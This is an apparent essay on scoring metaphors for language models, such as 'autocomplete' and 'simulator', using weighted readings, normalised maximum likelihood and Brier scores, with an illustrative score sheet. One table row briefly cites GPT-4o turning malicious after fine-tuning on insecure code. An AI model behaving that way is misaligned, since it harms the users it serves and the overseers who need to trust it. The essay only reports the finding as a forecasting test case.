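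which is slightly worse than a coin. Three questions prove nothing about these forecasters, who did well on most of the benchmarks, but beating a crowd on a handful of questions proves nothing either.

### Weights fixed beforehand

Suppose a metaphor has several readings, and reading $i$ gives a result $E$ the probability $P_i(E)$. If the scorer fixes a weight $w_i$ for each reading before the result, and the weights add up to 1, the metaphor's probability is

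$$P(E) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(E)$$

Take a metaphor with two readings and a model that is about to try a new task. One reading gives success a probability of 0.1 and has a weight of 0.7. The other gives success 0.9 and has a weight of 0.3. The metaphor's probability of success is then

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$$

If the model succeeds, the Brier score is 0.44. A user who picks the better reading after seeing the result will claim to have expected success with a probability of 0.9, which would score 0.01. If the model had failed, the same user could have picked the other reading and claimed to have expected failure with a probability of 0.9.

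The weights should reflect how people use the metaphor. A scorer could collect a hundred dated texts that explain language models as "autocomplete" and ask raters to sort them by reading. If the raters assign 60 of the texts to the strong reading, its weight is 0.6. The weak reading, that the program writes one token after another, doesn't predict which tasks a model will manage, so the scorer can give it the baseline's probability for every result. It then scores the same as the baseline.

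### When nobody stated any weights

Usually no such collection exists, and the users of a metaphor have never said how much they rely on each reading. Statisticians have the same problem with theories whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, they can set after seeing the data. Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006), in *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, describe a solution. For a metaphor, it means taking the probability from the best reading and dividing it by the sum, over all possible results, of the best reading's probability for each:

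$$P^*(E) = \frac{\max_i P_i(E)}{\sum_{E'} \max_i P_i(E')}$$

In the example, the best reading for success gives it 0.9, and the best reading for failure gives that 0.9 too. The corrected probability of success is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.9} = 0.5$$

so the metaphor does no better than a coin. The user's claims add up to 1.8, but the probabilities of success and failure have to add up to 1. As *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) points out, the sum of the best fits exceeds 1 in all but trivial cases.

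Myung and colleagues explain the problem in terms of sending a message. The shortest code for some data is the one that fits them best, but the receiver can't decode the message without knowing which code was used, and that choice depends on data the receiver hasn't seen. Similarly, nobody can bet on "whichever reading turns out to fit" before the result is known.

The size of the penalty from the correction depends on how far apart the readings are. If they give success 0.6 and 0.7, the best probability for failure is 0.4, and the corrected probability of success is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64, so the penalty is small. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, shows that counting a theory's adjustable parameters can miss how widely its predictions vary. He took two economic theories with two parameters each and used them to simulate the sure amounts of money that people would consider as good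 as each of 50 lotteries. One of the theories can fit a much wider range of answers than the other. When the narrower theory had produced the data, the normalised correction identified it 99 per cent of the time, compared with only 48 per cent for two standard methods that count parameters.

Even with the correction, users who believe their own weights should expect a better Brier score if they state them (0.22) than if they don't (0.25). In this case, the stated weights gave the actual result a probability of 0.34, while users who didn't state weights get 0.5. But if the model had failed, the stated weights would have given that result 0.66, against 0.5 for the other users.

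It also matters whether users keep to one reading. Suppose the model succeeds at five new tasks in a row, and each reading gives the same probability as before every time. If the users may choose only one reading for all five results, the best one gives this run a probability of $0.9^5$, or 0.59. The best fits for all 32 possible patterns of success and failure add up to 1.98, so the corrected probability is 0.30. If the users may switch readings after every result, the scorer has to correct each result separately, which gives

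$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

Sticking with one reading therefore earns about ten times as much probability as switching, even though the users chose it after the results.

### What a good fit shows

Psychologists often supported theories with adjustable parameters by showing that they fitted the data closely. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) call this a mistake. They argue that a reader also needs to know what results the theory couldn't have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory could have fitted any other plausible result. They found no case where a theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress.

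Myung and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. The theory that the coin has some unspecified fixed bias can be adjusted to fit any number of heads in ten tosses. After seven heads, this flexible theory fits best with a bias of 0.7, which gives that result a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.12 for a fair coin. The correction divides 0.27 by the sum of the theory's best fits for all eleven possible results, which is 4.66. This lowers its probability to 0.06, below the fair coin's 0.12. After ten heads, the flexible theory has the higher probability even after the correction, at 0.21 against 0.001. A flexible metaphor can therefore still score well, but it needs a more extreme result.

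Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting an unknown result than for accommodating a known one. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data that won't recur. If someone adds exceptions to "autocomplete" until it matches everything GPT-4 did well and badly, the metaphor will describe GPT-4 perfectly but may predict the next model's behavior very poorly.

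On this view, choosing a reading after the result is acceptable if the score includes a penalty for the choice, which the normalised correction determines. But the correction covers only the readings on the list. If somebody invents a new reading to fit a surprising result, nobody can say how many others they might have invented, so there is no sum to divide by. The scorer should add the new reading to the list for the next result and give it no credit for the result it was invented to fit.

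Many readings only allow or forbid results, without giving probabilities. Cueva describes an older measure for such cases, by the economist Reinhard Selten. The score is the share of results that a theory gets right minus the share of all possible results that it allows. For example, four yes-or-no results can form 16 patterns. If a metaphor's readings allow 12 of these and the true pattern is among them, the metaphor scores 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. If they allow all 16, it scores 0.

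*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* uses another method to judge an old scenario. It grades each statement from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. This gives bold statements more credit, but a rater who knows what happened will probably underestimate how difficult a correct prediction was.

### Silences, related results and the list of readings

A metaphor may have no implication for some results. If the scorer averages only over the results that its users addressed, they can get an excellent score by answering one easy question. It is better to enter the baseline's probability wherever the metaphor has no implication, so that those results don't change its score relative to the baseline, and to report how often this happened. When a question can't be resolved, the scorer should drop it for everyone. The survey that Epoch AI analysed also asked whether OpenAI would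 raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company removed the category, so no answer could be right or wrong.

Several results can also reflect the same fact. Four models peaked at the same cipher shift, but they had all learned from similar text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent successes. Cotra's two video tasks also overlap, since a system that can make the ten-minute film can almost certainly make the four-minute one.

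The way a scorer groups results can change the total a good deal. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with a scenario they had helped to write. Averaging by category put AI progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They preferred the category averages and put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, which they later raised to roughly 75 because of new data. For metaphors, a scorer can average within each group of related results and then across the groups, as long as the groups are fixed beforehand.

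Whoever writes the list of readings has even more influence. Suppose a metaphor's only reading gives success a probability of 0.9, and an opponent adds a reading that gives it 0.1. The normalised correction then cuts the metaphor's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, even if hardly anybody holds the added reading. With weights, a reading that 2 per cent of users hold would lower it only to 0.88. A reading should therefore go on the list only if someone can produce a text, dated before the result, that uses the metaphor that way. Users and opponents can both look for such texts.

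The person who chooses the scoring method and rules on the answers shouldn't also compete. Eli Lifland had both of those jobs for the 2025 survey, so he stayed anonymous on its leaderboard, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. Cotra graded her own forecasts, with help from two language models. They disagreed about the birthday party, and to her credit she leaned towards the stricter verdict, even though a yes would have helped her score.

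### A score sheet for "autocomplete" and "simulator"

The sheet below covers five results. For "autocomplete" it uses the strong reading, that a model has only surface patterns, and the middle reading, that a model keeps a bias towards common text. For "simulator" it uses a modest reading, that a model continues a text as its author might, and a bold one, that a model has learned rich models of people and the world. A "derived" prediction is one the scorer worked out from a reading.

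The probabilities assigned to the readings are illustrative, as are all the baselines except the last. Each number is the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

| Result | "Autocomplete" (illustrative) | "Simulator" (illustrative) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decodes rot-13 better than rot-12 | Derived: strong 0.60, middle 0.95 | Unscorable: baseline entered | 0.50 |
| Chatbots can't keep to a secret word without their private reasoning | Derived: 0.90 on both readings | Registered: 0.90 on both readings | 0.50 |
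| GPT-4o turns malicious after training on insecure code | Derived: strong 0.02, middle 0.10 | Derived: modest 0.10, bold 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o draws all five scenes in Alexander's bet | Unscorable | Unscorable | None |
| A language model helps to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027 | Derived: strong 0.01, middle 0.07 | Derived: modest 0.07, bold 0.20 | 0.07 |

The only registered cell is Shanahan and colleagues' prediction about twenty questions, a game closely related to the Hangman test. They gave no number, so the 0.90 is illustrative, like the other values. The image bet is excluded because Vitor argued from the lack of a world model and used neither metaphor. The baseline for the insecure code result is low because the researchers surveyed found that result highly surprising.

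The baseline for the proof is Todd's forecast of a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by December 2027. He was more optimistic than most, since the median answer in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. Claude and Levent Alpöge completed the proof in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

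Todd also recalls that Marcus called a 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Marcus has used the autocomplete metaphor, but nothing in Todd's account suggests that Marcus based this remark on it, so the cell stays "derived".

To fill in the scores, take the insecure code and suppose that the strong reading of "autocomplete" has a weight of 0.7. The metaphor's probability for what happened is

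$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.044$$

and its Brier score for that row is $0.956^2$, or 0.91. Averaging the four usable rows gives these totals, where lower is better:

| Weights (illustrative) | "Autocomplete", Brier | "Simulator", Brier | "Autocomplete", logarithmic | "Simulator", logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and bold readings 0.7 each | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.79 | 0.95 |
| Strong and bold readings 0.1 each | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
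| No weights, normalised correction | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.93 |
| Baseline, for comparison | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

If most users hold the strong and bold readings, "simulator" scores clearly better. If most hold the middle and modest readings, "autocomplete" scores slightly better on the Brier score and the two tie on the logarithmic score. That lead comes entirely from the ciphers, where "simulator" gave no useful prediction.

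The choice of scoring rule can also change the result. With a weight of 0.7 on the strong reading, "autocomplete" scores better than the baseline on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, which penalizes the probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 much more heavily. A scorer who chose the rule after seeing these totals could therefore make the metaphor look either better or worse than the baseline.

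A more basic weakness is that somebody who knew all five results made up the numbers. A real sheet would need probabilities from people who didn't know the results, and far more than four usable rows. But even invented numbers show which facts would settle the ranking. If the strong reading of "autocomplete" keeps its weight of 0.1, "simulator" ranks first on the Brier score once the weight of its bold reading passes about 0.29. Anyone who disputes the ranking can count in old texts how many people who called language models simulators meant the bold reading.
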